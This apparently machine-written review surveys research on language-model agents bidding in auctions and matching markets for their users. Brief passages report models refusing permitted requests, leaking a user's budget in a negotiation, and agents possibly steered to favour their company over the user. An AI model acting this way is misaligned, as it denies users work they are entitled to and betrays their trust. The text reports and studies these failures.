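Zhu and colleagues tested prompts to plan ahead in a different setting, a procedure that assigns students to schools. Students do best to rank the schools honestly, because a rejection only sends their application to their next choice. The models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Asking them to think one step ahead, to what they would do after a rejection, raised the error rate to 7.8 percent, with most of the increase in GPT-4o and Gemma. Telling them that rejections are harmless cut it to 0.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that planning helped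 the models come up with strategies they didn't need.

A simpler alternative to running a clock auction is to describe the sealed auction as if it were one. Shah and colleagues told models to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out as a clock raised the price. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. They say the two improvements match the human evidence, but the match is loose because Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that people improved after watching a clock resolve their bids, not after reading about one.

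### Better bids without better explanations

The two most helpful texts in the table improved the bids but not the plans. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its main point. The instruction to consider worst cases made the plans sound more careful but did not detectably improve the bids. In the clock auction, Claude left close to its value whether or not its plan stated the rule for leaving. Its exit price was 27 cents from its value when the plan stated the rule and 43 cents away when it didn't.

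When a model's plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid close to it, so mistakes in its bids were usually already in the plan. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about as often in first-price auctions as in second-price ones, and its bids averaged 82 percent of its value in the former and 88 percent in the latter. A user whose best bid differs from what the model would bid has a reason to lie to it about the item's value. Suppose the user values an item at $30 and faces two rivals who each bid a fixed fraction of their values. In the first-price auction, the best bid is $20, but GPT-4o would bid about $24.60 at its average rate, so the user would do better to report a value of about $24.40. In the second-price auction, the best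 bid is $30, but GPT-4o would bid about $26.40, so the user would do better to report about $34. A clock or a safety statement that made the model bid correctly would also remove the user's reason to lie.

A model can reason at length and still choose a bid that doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave six small reasoning models bidding problems with a menu of possible bids, based on eBay prices and a simulated ad market. The models sometimes failed to choose the best bid even when it ranked first by the values they had written down, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. A firm that uses another company's bidding agent may be able to read the agent's reasoning, but it would learn more by checking the agent's bids on problems with known answers.

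The software that extracts the bid can also make mistakes, which would cost the user money in a real auction. One of the six models, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, scored 42 percent when the test required an answer before the model's reasoning had formally ended, and 84 percent when the test ended the reasoning first. In an early run of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 4 Scout appeared to bid less truthfully than it did because the program read the first number in each response as the bid.

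### Stronger models and a change of wording

Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models partly because those models make enough errors to study, but all four were old by late 2026. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard instructions, these models' sealed bids were on average only 3 cents from their values, which left almost no error for the payoff tree and the safety statement to correct. Another language model labelled 45 percent of their plans as explaining why honest bidding was safe, compared with 2.7 percent of the older models' plans.

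Rewording the auction rules made some models bid much further from their values. The new text described the highest rival bid as the bidder's "price to win" and said that a bidder who beat it would win and pay that price. This is the second-price rule without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by an average of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

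In 145 of its plans, Sonnet mistakenly used the best strategy for a first-price auction, although it was bidding in a different kind of auction. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value, so a bidder that valued the item at $30 would bid $20. In the earlier example, that bid reduces expected profit by about a quarter. Sonnet derived the first-price strategy correctly, so a user who checked only the derivation might have approved the plan.

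### The winner's curse

In all the experiments so far, bidders know what the item is worth to them. In a *common-value* auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. An oil field is the standard example. Ad space can be similar when several shops sell the same product and none knows how likely a group of viewers is to buy.

The highest bidder tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. A bidder that ignores this is likely to win when it has overestimated the item's value and then lose money, which economists call the *winner's curse*. In Shah and colleagues' main common-value setting, each estimate is equally likely to be off by any amount up to $20 in either direction. The highest of n estimates is too high by an average of 20 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) dollars, or $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. Bidders therefore need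 to allow for a larger error when they have more rivals.

GPT-4o bid too high. In first-price auctions, the winner lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit in the seven-bidder auctions. In second-price auctions, the winner gained an average of $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. The winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, which offsets part of its own overbidding.

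GPT-5-mini also had trouble with common-value auctions. Shah and colleagues measure errors in these auctions on a separate scale, and the model's error scores were 30 percent in first-price auctions and 15 percent in second-price ones, compared with 48 and 18 percent for people. The model did better than people but was far from the near-perfect bidding it had shown when it knew its own value. Each of its scores comes from only 30 observations, but all five models, like people, did worse under the first-price rule.

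*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports similar problems with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both shaded their bids but still bid too aggressively when the item seemed valuable. Feedback on past auctions made the winner's curse less severe. The models bid against programs, some meant to imitate people and others to follow the theoretical equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy was sometimes not the best response to aggressive language models, so one model's mistakes may change how everyone else should bid.

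### What a better interface still offers

A clock or a safety statement does little to improve the accuracy of a model that already bids its value. Clear instructions still matter, as Sonnet's mistake shows. An auction site could test its wording on several models before using it. Simple formats may also remain useful to firms that place many bids with small, cheap models.

In a clock auction with steps of 50 cents, a bidder that values an item at $30 has to make about 60 decisions instead of one. That would be slow and expensive if each decision required a call to a language model, and impractical for ads that a website sells in a fraction of a second.

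A clock auction helps even a bidder that reasons perfectly, because the bidder's best strategy doesn't depend on trusting the auctioneer. It does best to stay until the price reaches its value, even if the auctioneer has invented a rival. Li proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are also the ones an auctioneer can run using only promises that each participant can check alone. A sealed second-price auction lacks this protection, because a bidder can't check the second-highest bid.

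If ordinary code submitted the value as the bid, the language model would only have to work out what the item is worth to its user. The experiments with private values don't test this task, because they give the model the value at the start.

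## A bid cap that makes exaggeration pay

Strong language models bid almost exactly as theory recommends when they know what an item is worth to their user, so the user gains nothing by giving them a false value. But a firm might limit its agent's bids in case the agent makes an expensive mistake, and a platform might impose a limit on all its customers. Dube showed in July 2026 that some limits give users a reason to lie even to an agent that bids perfectly.

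Suppose the shop values an item at $200 and bids in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A bid of b dollars wins with probability b/300, so the shop's expected payoff is (200 − b) × b/300. The best bid is $100, which earns $33.33 on average. The shop's agent accordingly bids half of whatever value the shop reports.

Now suppose a cap reduces high bids before they reach the auction. It leaves bids of up to $40 unchanged, but counts only 40 cents of each dollar above that. The agent bids as if there were no cap. If the shop reports $200, the agent bids $100, the cap cuts the bid to 40 + 0.4 × 60 = $64, and the shop's expected payoff is 136 × 64/300 = $29.01. If the shop reports $380 instead, the agent bids $190, and the cap cuts that to 40 + 0.4 × 150 = $100. This is the bid the shop wanted, and its expected payoff is $33.33, which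 is $4.32 more than if it reports truthfully.

### The bids a principal can reach

A principal that delegates its bidding can choose only what to report, and there may be bids that no report would produce. Dube therefore compares the result of an honest report only with the bids that some other report would have produced. The *within-range regret* is how much less the honest report earns than the best of those bids.

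Let θ be the principal's true preferences, t its report and π(t) the bid that reaches the auction, after any cap. Let U(m) be the principal's true expected payoff from a bid of m when all the other principals report honestly to their agents. The reachable bids are the values that π(t) takes as t varies. Within-range regret is

W = (highest U(m) over all reachable bids m) − U(π(θ)),

and the most the principal can gain by misreporting is

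G = (highest U(π(t)) over all possible reports t) − U(π(θ)).

The reachable bids are exactly those that some report produces, so choosing the best report is the same as choosing the best reachable bid, and G = W. In the shop's case, both are $4.32.

Honest reporting is optimal exactly when W is zero, meaning an honest report already produces the best reachable bid. Dube calls an agent with this property "loyal". The proof doesn't depend on the auction's rules, so it applies to first-price auctions, second-price auctions and mechanisms that aren't auctions.

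Within-range regret can be much smaller than ordinary regret, which is measured against all possible bids. Suppose a stricter cap lowers every bid above $40 to $40. An honest shop then earns $21.33, which is $12 less than a bid of $100 would earn. But no report can produce a bid above $40, so within-range regret is zero and the shop gains nothing by misreporting. Dube also generated 60,000 random games. Within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 percent of them and zero in 20 percent.

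Loyalty in this sense is a low standard, because an agent can meet it without giving the shop any reason to use it. For example, an agent that bids $1 whatever the shop reports counts as loyal, since it has only one reachable bid and the shop has no reason to lie to it.

### Three things a limit can't do at once

Dube's main result about limits is a trilemma. Let a* be the best bid the principal could reach before the limit, and assume that no other reachable bid is equally good. No limit can do all of the following:

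- move the honest bid away from a*
- keep honest reporting optimal
- leave a* reachable through some report

To see why, suppose a* is still reachable. The limit only removes options, so a* is still the best reachable bid. If honest reporting is also optimal, the honest bid must earn as much as a*. Only a* earns that much, so the honest bid is a*, and the limit hasn't changed it.

The table shows how this works for a shop that values the item at $200.

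| Limit on the agent's bid | Bid after an honest report | Payoff from an honest report | Payoff from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Bids above $150 become $150 | $100 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Only 40 cents of each dollar above $40 counts | $64 | $29.01 | $33.33 |
| The same, but the result can't exceed $80 | $64 | $29.01 | $32.00 |
| Bids above $40 become $40 | $40 | $21.33 | $21.33 |

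With the $150 limit, the shop does best by being honest and can still get the best bid, $100, but only because the limit doesn't affect an honest shop. The soft cap in the third row changes an honest shop's bid but leaves the $100 bid reachable, so the shop gains by lying. The $40 limit also changes an honest shop's bid. Honesty is still optimal, but the shop can no longer get the $100 bid.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but a more detailed version helps in designing a limit. Under both soft caps, an honest shop loses $4.32. Without the $80 ceiling, the shop can recover all of it by lying. With the ceiling, it can recover $2.99 by reporting $280, but not the other $1.33. Dube proves that moving the honest bid a given distance from a* costs the principal at least a certain amount, so the designer can't avoid the loss but can choose how much of it a lie would recover.

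The honest shop earns $29.01 under the soft cap and only $21.33 under the $40 limit, so making honesty optimal is not always in the principal's interest. A firm that wants to prevent large bids might still prefer the $40 limit, because the soft cap restrains only the people who don't know they should exaggerate.

If everyone learns to exaggerate, a soft cap may have no effect on the market. In a second-price auction, each principal has one bid that is best whatever the others do. If a cap leaves those bids reachable, every principal can exaggerate just enough to reach its own. The same bidders then win at the same prices as without the cap.

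In other settings, a limit can do harm even though each principal's best action stays reachable in Dube's sense. Suppose two firms' agents each choose between a joint project and a safe one. The joint project pays each firm 4 if both choose it, but a firm that chooses it alone gets nothing. The safe project always pays 3. If the other agent is equally likely to choose either project, the safe one pays more on average, so a rule that forbids the joint project leaves each firm's best action available. But the rule also prevents the firms from coordinating on the joint project, which could have earned them 8 in total instead of 6.

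### Twenty-five models under a soft cap

Dube tested the soft cap on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The auction was the one in the shop's example, with one rival whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Dube told each model to maximise its client's expected surplus, gave it 25 reported values, from 50 to 650 in steps of 25, and applied the cap to the bid it returned for each. The models didn't know about the cap. For true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, Dube then compared the payoff from the honest report with the payoff from the best of the 25 reports.

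Exaggerating the reported value was profitable with every model. Seventeen of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, always bid half the reported value, up to a maximum of 300, so their results were identical.

| True value | Honest bid after the cap | Payoff from an honest report | Best report tested | Gain from that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | $8.21 | $125 | $0.12 |
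| $150 | $54 | $17.28 | $250 | $1.47 |
| $200 | $64 | $29.01 | $375 | $4.32 |
| $250 | $74 | $43.41 | $500 | $8.67 |
| $300 | $84 | $60.48 | $600 | $14.40 |

On average, the gain was $5.79 and the best report was 1.76 times the true value. An honest user lost about 15 percent of the profit available without the cap. The loss was larger for users with high values, because the cap cuts high bids the most.

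The other eight models had average regrets between $2.24, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and $5.77, for GPT-4o. Smaller models such as Flash-Lite bid less accurately, and some of their errors happened to offset part of the cap's effect, so a lower regret doesn't mean that a model served its users better.

Given that a model bids half the reported value, the rest of the result follows by arithmetic. The experiment shows that many current models can consistently work out the best bid in a simple first-price auction. When Dube repeated some of the questions to five of the models, they gave the same bids every time. Lying pays because of the cap, which Dube chose to impose. Dube suggests that safety training could create a similar incentive to misdescribe a request when the training changes a model's answer but a better one is still obtainable. This is an interpretation, because the experiment didn't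 measure any model's safety training.

A second-price version gives better evidence that the cap causes the exaggeration, because users in a second-price auction without a cap have no reason to lie. Dube ran it on five models, one from each company, and all five bid the reported value, up to 300. If the shop reports its true value of $200, the cap cuts the bid to $104. When the shop wins, it pays half its bid on average, so its expected payoff is (104/300) × (200 − 52) = $51.31. If it reports $300, the cap cuts the bid to $144 and the expected payoff is $61.44.

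Across the five true values, the best report in the second-price auction averaged 1.54 times the true value, with an average gain of $5.44. Exaggeration didn't help when the true value was $300, because the models were already bidding their maximum. In another first-price test, where the rival's bid ranged only from 0 to 200, the best report averaged 1.55 times the true value.

### Choosing an allowed bid or altering a chosen one

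The soft cap alters a bid after the agent has chosen it. A designer could instead tell the agent which bids it may submit and let it choose the best one for its principal. An honest principal then gets the best allowed bid, so the principal can't gain by lying. The agent would be loyal even if the list of allowed bids were very short.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, use the same idea to explain a mechanism to a participant in two steps. Other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes, and the participant gets whichever outcome on the menu she ranked highest. Her own report can't change the menu, so ranking honestly never hurts her.

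In one of their examples, each applicant in a fixed order receives her favourite remaining school. If a clerk instead gave her the next available school on her list after that one, she would have a reason to list a decoy above her real favourite. The soft cap similarly gives the shop a reason to report $380, because its agent will then choose a bid the shop doesn't want, and the cap will turn that bid into one the shop does want.

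A limit that changes bids can still be safe if it always produces the best allowed bid. The $40 limit does this for a shop that wants to bid $100, because $40 is the closest bid it can make.

Dube tested the difference on the five models from the second-price experiment, again in the first-price auction with bids from 0 to 300. Each model chose its bid from a menu of a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reported value, instead of bidding under a cap. Four models chose half, which is the best bid, so their users had nothing to gain by lying. GPT-4o chose three quarters, which cost an honest user an average of $9.39, more than under the soft cap. A user with a value of $200 would do better to report about $133 to GPT-4o, because three quarters of that is $100, the best bid. When Dube shuffled the menu, GPT-4o still chose three quarters in 14 of 15 trials.

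This test is less informative than it appears. An honest user's menu always included the bid the model would have made with no limit, so the four successful models gave up nothing. The menu also changed with the user's report, which the two-step descriptions rule out. A stronger test would offer a fixed list of bids that excluded some users' best bid.

In a further test, the original cap stayed in place but the models were told its formula. With a value of $200, the right response is to bid $190, which the cap reduces to $100. Gemini 2.5 Flash's regret fell to zero and Claude Sonnet 5's to 9 cents. The other three models got the arithmetic wrong, so knowing the formula left their users worse off. Regret rose to $14.10 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, $9.50 for GPT-4o and $8.98 for Grok 4.3.

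Whoever set the cap might object even to the successful responses. Gemini and Sonnet removed the user's reason to exaggerate by exaggerating the bid themselves, so the cap no longer held down the bids that reached the auction, and it failed if it was meant to limit spending.

### Which earlier results the rule explains

Dube presents G = W as a rule that unifies earlier results about auto-bidders. It does explain cases in which a user can gain even if rivals don't react, such as understating an item's value to GPT-4o in a first-price auction or lowering a target CPA after Google's August change.

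Dube's rule doesn't explain the main result of Alimohammadi and colleagues because it holds the rivals' agents fixed. In their four-query example, an advertiser with a $20 budget can benefit from reporting $10 because its rival's multiplier falls from 0.91 to about 0.22. If the multiplier stayed at 0.91, the $10 budget would buy only the first query, and the advertiser's value would fall from $42.10 to $2.10. With the rival fixed, no report within the true budget beats the honest one, so within-range regret is zero and the rule predicts that honest reporting is optimal.

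The agents studied by Kolumbus and Nisan raise the same problem. They end up with almost no regret, yet users can gain by lying to them in a second-price auction, because a false report changes what the rival's agent learns. Users can't gain by lying in a first-price auction.

The rule can cover these cases if π(t) stands for everything the agent does over time and U includes the rivals' reactions. G and W are then still equal, by the same argument. But the rule becomes much less useful, because an agent that responds as well as possible to its rivals might no longer count as loyal, and calculating its regret would require predicting how all the other agents would react to every possible report.

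Dube's rule is therefore most useful for finding faults in a single agent or in a limit placed on it. Dube leaves open whether it would be an equilibrium for every user to exaggerate, and how that would affect the seller's revenue.

### Reasons to doubt an agent's loyalty

An agent may miss the best reachable bid because it makes mistakes, because a cap limits its bids, or because it is working for somebody else. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, warn that companies may steer their agents to favour the company over the user. They found no requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts of interest, and they want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop and deploy agents, especially in areas such as finance and health care.

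Contracts don't currently fill the gap. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Greenwood proposes that companies building agents on these models promise specific behaviour that outsiders can test. In a trial of this approach, GPT-4o mini was given a written list of duties and passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. It repeatedly refused requests it had permission to carry out.

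Tests of loyalty measure different things. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that keeps its principal's secrets from the other side and resists manipulation. It reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget during a rental negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) also counts refusing a principal's reasonable requests as a failure, and three of the 13 models tested failed mostly in this way. An agent that always chose the best bid in a sealed auction could still do badly on either test, because a sealed auction involves no conversation in which the agent could reveal a secret or be talked into a bad deal.

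Dube considers it an open problem to certify whose interests an agent serves. Until someone solves it, the advice to principals is to reveal only what the agent needs to make the best bid. That is easier to follow when the principal reports a single number than when it gives a long description of what it wants.

### A certificate that has to be renewed

Users can't easily work out whether lying to an agent would benefit them. Dube proposes that a platform estimate the most a user could gain by lying and publish the estimate in a certificate. The certificate would also identify the auction and the exact versions of the agents, and give the number of samples and the level of confidence.

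An exact calculation is usually impossible because there are too many combinations of users' values to check. With 30 rivals who can each have one of two values, there are more than a billion. Dube proves that the general problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a task with no known efficient method.

The estimate uses a method from *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019). The tester draws a sample of users' values, tries a limited set of true and false reports, and finds the lie with the highest average gain. The best lie may not be in the set. Suppose a click is worth $10 to the shop, the auction is first-price and the highest rival bid is always $7. If the agent bids whatever the shop reports and the tester tries only reports of $0, $5 and $10, honesty looks optimal, even though a report of $7.01 would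 have earned $2.99.

Balcan and colleagues prove that an evenly spaced grid works well if rivals' bids are spread out, because few bids then fall between any two neighbouring grid points. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. In Dube's experiment, the grid left out the shop's ideal report of $380, but reporting $375 instead reduced its earnings by less than a cent.

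They developed the method for testing auctions, and Dube applies it to an auction and its bidding agents together. Testing an auto-bidder that uses a single multiplier takes a manageable number of samples. A language model that accepts any text is much harder to test because there is no obvious grid of possible descriptions.

Computer searches also tend to underestimate the gain from lying. Dube recommends using an exact search, which always finds the best lie, or at least a search that starts from many points, and then adding a margin for sampling error. But a search from many starting points can still miss the best lie, and the exact methods Dube cites work only for agents with a simple mathematical structure.

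The certificate can also go out of date when the agents are updated. If an update changes each agent's bids by at most Δ, Dube shows that the largest gain from lying can rise by at most 2LnΔ, where n is the number of agents and L measures how strongly payoffs depend on bids. With two agents, an L of 1 and a margin of 20 cents added to its estimate, the platform would need a new certificate once updates had moved either agent's bids by a total of 5 cents. The number of new certificates therefore depends on how far the bids move in total, not on the number of updates.

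This calculation assumes that a small change in a bid changes payoffs only slightly. In an ordinary auction, a one-cent change can decide who wins, so the assumption is reasonable only when payoffs are averaged over many rivals whose bids are well spread out.

The certificate holds the rivals' agents fixed, as does the rule it is based on. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents might therefore pass in a second-price auction even though their users could profit by lying.

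A certificate is also of little use if nobody knows that the agent has changed. Companies often update the model behind a name without changing the name. Dube recorded the dates of the experiment, July 11 to 14, partly because providers could reassign the names of most of the 25 models to newer versions at any time.

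## Language-model agents that learn a person's preferences and report them

In most of the cases so far, the principal reports a single number, such as the value of a click. A buyer who wants several related items has far more to report and may never have figured out most of it. A language model could help, because the buyer can describe what they want in ordinary words and let the agent work out the numbers.

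### Too many bundles to value

In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid for bundles of items. This is useful when items are worth more together than apart, like a tablet and its pencil, or worth less together, like two similar tablets. Governments use these auctions to sell radio spectrum, and companies use them to buy freight services and industrial supplies.

With m items, there are 2^m − 1 possible bundles, which is 63 for six items and 1,048,575 for twenty. In many of these auctions, bidders answer questions over many rounds instead of submitting a full list, but that can also be slow. Canada's 2014 auction of mobile spectrum took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

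Another solution is a simpler form. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes Course Match, the system Wharton and Columbia Business School use to assign places in courses. Each student gives every course a value from 0 to 100 and can raise or lower the value of any pair by up to 200 points. If a student gives two courses 60 and 50 and adds 30 for taking both, the pair is worth 140. With 25 courses, there are 300 pairs, and students have no simple way to say "I'd like Fridays off". In a laboratory study, students used few of the form's features and sometimes made mistakes.

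Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could make more market designs practical by lowering the cost of finding out what people want.

### An agent that asks and guesses

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a language-model agent between each bidder and the auctioneer. They used an existing auction design, which works as follows:

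1. Each agent submits a list of bundles with values. The auctioneer treats any other bundle as worth the same as the most valuable listed bundle inside it.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value according to the lists. Each person's price for a bundle is the value that their own agent gave it.
3. Each agent indicates whether its person is satisfied with the proposed bundle at those prices. If everyone is, the auction ends. Otherwise, the agents of the unsatisfied people revise their lists and the auctioneer returns to step 2.

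Because the prices match the listed values, a person who would rather have a different bundle usually reveals that their agent has undervalued it.

One of the simulated bidders, a digital artist named Cecilia, values an Apple Pencil Pro alone at $120 and the pencil and an iPad Air together at $720. A conventional agent, which asks only fixed types of question, might start with an empty list and ask what she would like if everything were free. She picks the iPad, the pencil and a pair of AirPods. The agent then asks what that bundle is worth, and what it would be worth without each item in turn. Removing the AirPods doesn't lower the value, so the agent lists the iPad and pencil together at $720. After these five questions, the auctioneer still treats the iPad alone as worthless to her.

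The language-model agents keep a transcript of the conversation. In the simplest version, the model reads it and decides whether to ask about a bundle's value, ask what Cecilia would prefer at the current prices, or accept the proposed bundle for her. In a second version, the model also estimates the value of every bundle she hasn't given a value for. The agent multiplies each estimate by 0.75, because an overestimate could make her pay more than the bundle is worth to her. If the model estimates that the iPad alone is worth $600, the agent lists it at $450. In a third version, the model starts by writing an open question. Cecilia's agent asked what electronics she wanted and how much she would bid at most. She answered that she mainly wanted the pencil, for up to $120, and would consider bundles with an iPad if they helped her art.

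Huang and colleagues measured efficiency as the total value of the allocation divided by the highest total possible. The table shows the average number of exchanges each bidder had with their agent before the auction reached 75 percent efficiency.

| Agent | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed types of question, no language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates the other bundles | 4 |
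| The same, with an open question at the start | 2 |

The speed therefore comes from guessing, not from choosing better questions. Guesses are less useful for getting the last details right, so Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid. It used the fastest method for the first ten rounds, then switched to the conventional questions and shrank the remaining guesses by 5 percent a round. The hybrid gained efficiency quickly at first and eventually found the best allocation. It needed about ten more exchanges than the conventional agent to learn a bidder's values exactly.

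With these agents, the bidder doesn't have to consider every bundle, but the model still makes a separate estimate for each one. This is easy with the six items in these auctions but impractical with twenty.

The bidders may also have been unusually easy for their agents to understand, because GPT-4o mini played both. The model gave each of the 27 bidders, who took part in nine auctions of three, a written description with dollar values for some bundles and rules for working out others. In valuing an iPad Air with an older pencil for Cecilia, the model priced the pencil at $80 instead of $120 because it was inferior, then took 10 percent off the whole bundle for the same reason. The resulting $612 counted as her true value. Another copy of the same model may be more likely to reason this way than a real artist.

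Huang and colleagues checked that Gemini 1.5 Flash derived similar values from the same descriptions, so the values don't depend on one company's model. Real buyers may still be less predictable.

### Answering 300 questions for a student

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to Course Match. The student fills in the usual form and writes a paragraph about what they want. A language model reads the paragraph and answers roughly 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A neural network learns the student's values from the form and these answers, and the system uses the network's predictions to choose a schedule.

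In simulations, this raised the value of the average student's schedule by 19.3 percent compared with using the form alone. An earlier system that had students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14.2 percent. The new system gave 74 percent of students a better schedule and 26 percent a worse one.

The language model chose the right schedule in only about 72 percent of comparisons, so much of the gain came from how the system handled its mistakes. Three features mattered:

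- The model had to list the relevant courses, preferences and interactions before answering. Without this step, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent and the gain to 3.3 percent, which could have been chance.
- The neural network used a training method that tolerates wrong answers. With a standard method, the gain was 8.3 percent.
- The system chose comparisons that would help it find the best schedule. With other ways of choosing them, the gain was about 10 or 11 percent.

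Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with the tolerant training method, a student's true values fit the model's answers best as long as more than half of those answers are right. In practice, the answers had to be more accurate than that to improve schedules. When they replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes, 65 percent accuracy raised the value of schedules by 18 percent and 60 percent accuracy raised it by 4 percent. At 55 percent accuracy, the value fell by 14 percent, so students would have been better off with the form alone.

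At 70 percent accuracy, the program produced a gain of 26.5 percent, more than the real language model produced at 72 percent accuracy. The tests weren't identical, but one possible reason is that a model that misreads a student's paragraph repeats the mistake in many comparisons, while random mistakes tend to cancel out.

These students were simulated too. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned each student's numerical values into a paragraph. When students made about half as many mistakes on the form, and less serious ones, the gain fell to about 4 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

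### Agents that already know the preferences

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino's *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tests a later step, in which the agent knows what its principal wants and has to decide what to tell the market. Five applicants each seek one of five places, without payments. Each applicant's agent receives a "True Preference List" and submits a ranking, which may differ from that list. Every agent knows everyone else's preferences, which makes it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get its applicant a better place.

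GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the agents in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries. With five sets of preferences and 100 trials of each combination, there were 3,000 trials of each of these five procedures:

- **Deferred acceptance:** Applicants apply to their first choice. Each employer or school provisionally keeps its favourite and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A place becomes final only when there are no more rejections.
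- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA):** This version looks for applicants who held a place for a while, kept somebody else out and then lost it. It cancels those applications and runs the procedure again.
- **Boston:** Applicants apply in the same way, but every acceptance is final immediately.
- **Random serial dictatorship:** Applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets their favourite remaining place.
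- **Top trading cycles:** Applicants who have priority for places they want less can trade that priority for places they want more.

The next table shows how often agents submitted their true list. The human figures come from earlier experiments. The first two rows compare people and agents with the same preferences, while the other comparisons are looser.

| Procedure | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest agents | Honest people |
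|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Much lower than in the other rows | Many misreport |

The agents were more honest than people under both versions of deferred acceptance. People had been more honest under EADA than under the ordinary version, although only the ordinary version guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. The agents were more honest under the ordinary version, as theory would predict. However, the sample prompt for ordinary deferred acceptance in the paper's appendix also contains EADA's extra stage. This may be a printing error, but if the agents received that prompt, the comparison between the two versions is unreliable.

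Under the Boston procedure, lying about preferences usually helped. Suppose an applicant prefers firm X to firm Y and ranks them in that order. X hires someone else, and Y has already given its only place to someone who ranked it first, even though Y would have preferred this applicant. The applicant would have got the place at Y by ranking it first. Agents that misreported in this way often got their principals a better place.

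A loyal agent therefore sometimes has to be dishonest towards the market, like software that shades bids in a first-price auction.

Under EADA, by contrast, misreporting often left the principal worse off, so these lies were probably mistakes. The agents also misreported under top trading cycles, where lying can't help. Both procedures are complicated, and GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might do better. Agents were also less honest when the same underlying problem was described as a job market than when it was described as either of the two school markets.

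Some agents named the procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that organisers publish explanations of their procedures so that future models learn from them. If the agents relied on what they had learned from textbooks, they might do worse in an unfamiliar market.

The procedures generally produced better matches than free negotiation, in which the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. A match is *stable* if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. When negotiating partners met at random, the rate was at most 60 percent in any setting. When applicants could choose whom to approach, it was usually below 70 percent, although it reached 99 or 100 percent in three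 settings.

The results were similar for efficiency, where a match is efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient matches in at least 99 percent of trials, compared with at most 46 percent for negotiation between random partners. Misreporting visibly reduced efficiency under top trading cycles, where fewer than half of the matches were efficient in some versions of the job market.

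### Three reasons for a wrong report

Suppose a bundle is worth $720 to a buyer but her agent reports $540. The agent may have misunderstood her, she may have deliberately given it a low figure, or the agent may be favouring another buyer. The auctioneer sees the same bid in each case, but better questions would help with the first problem, a different payment rule with the second, and a different operator with the third.

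Huang et al. and Soumalias et al. address the first problem, mistaken inference, though only with simulated people. More data about other people may not solve it. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) models a platform that finds someone a partner by comparing imperfect AI copies of people. When personalities are complex enough, meeting just two people in person gives a better expected match than using the platform, however many candidates it has. A larger pool contains better partners, but the platform still has to choose among them using inaccurate copies.

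None of the three studies tests whether people would mislead their agents. Huang and colleagues assume honest communication, and Dube notes that this leaves out people's incentive to misreport. The incentive is strong in Huang and colleagues' auction because each winner pays the value that their agent listed. As in a first-price auction, Cecilia could gain by understating what the pencil is worth to her. Her agent lists the values she states in full but reduces its own guesses by a quarter, so she would also pay less for a bundle if the agent guessed its value correctly than if she stated that value honestly.

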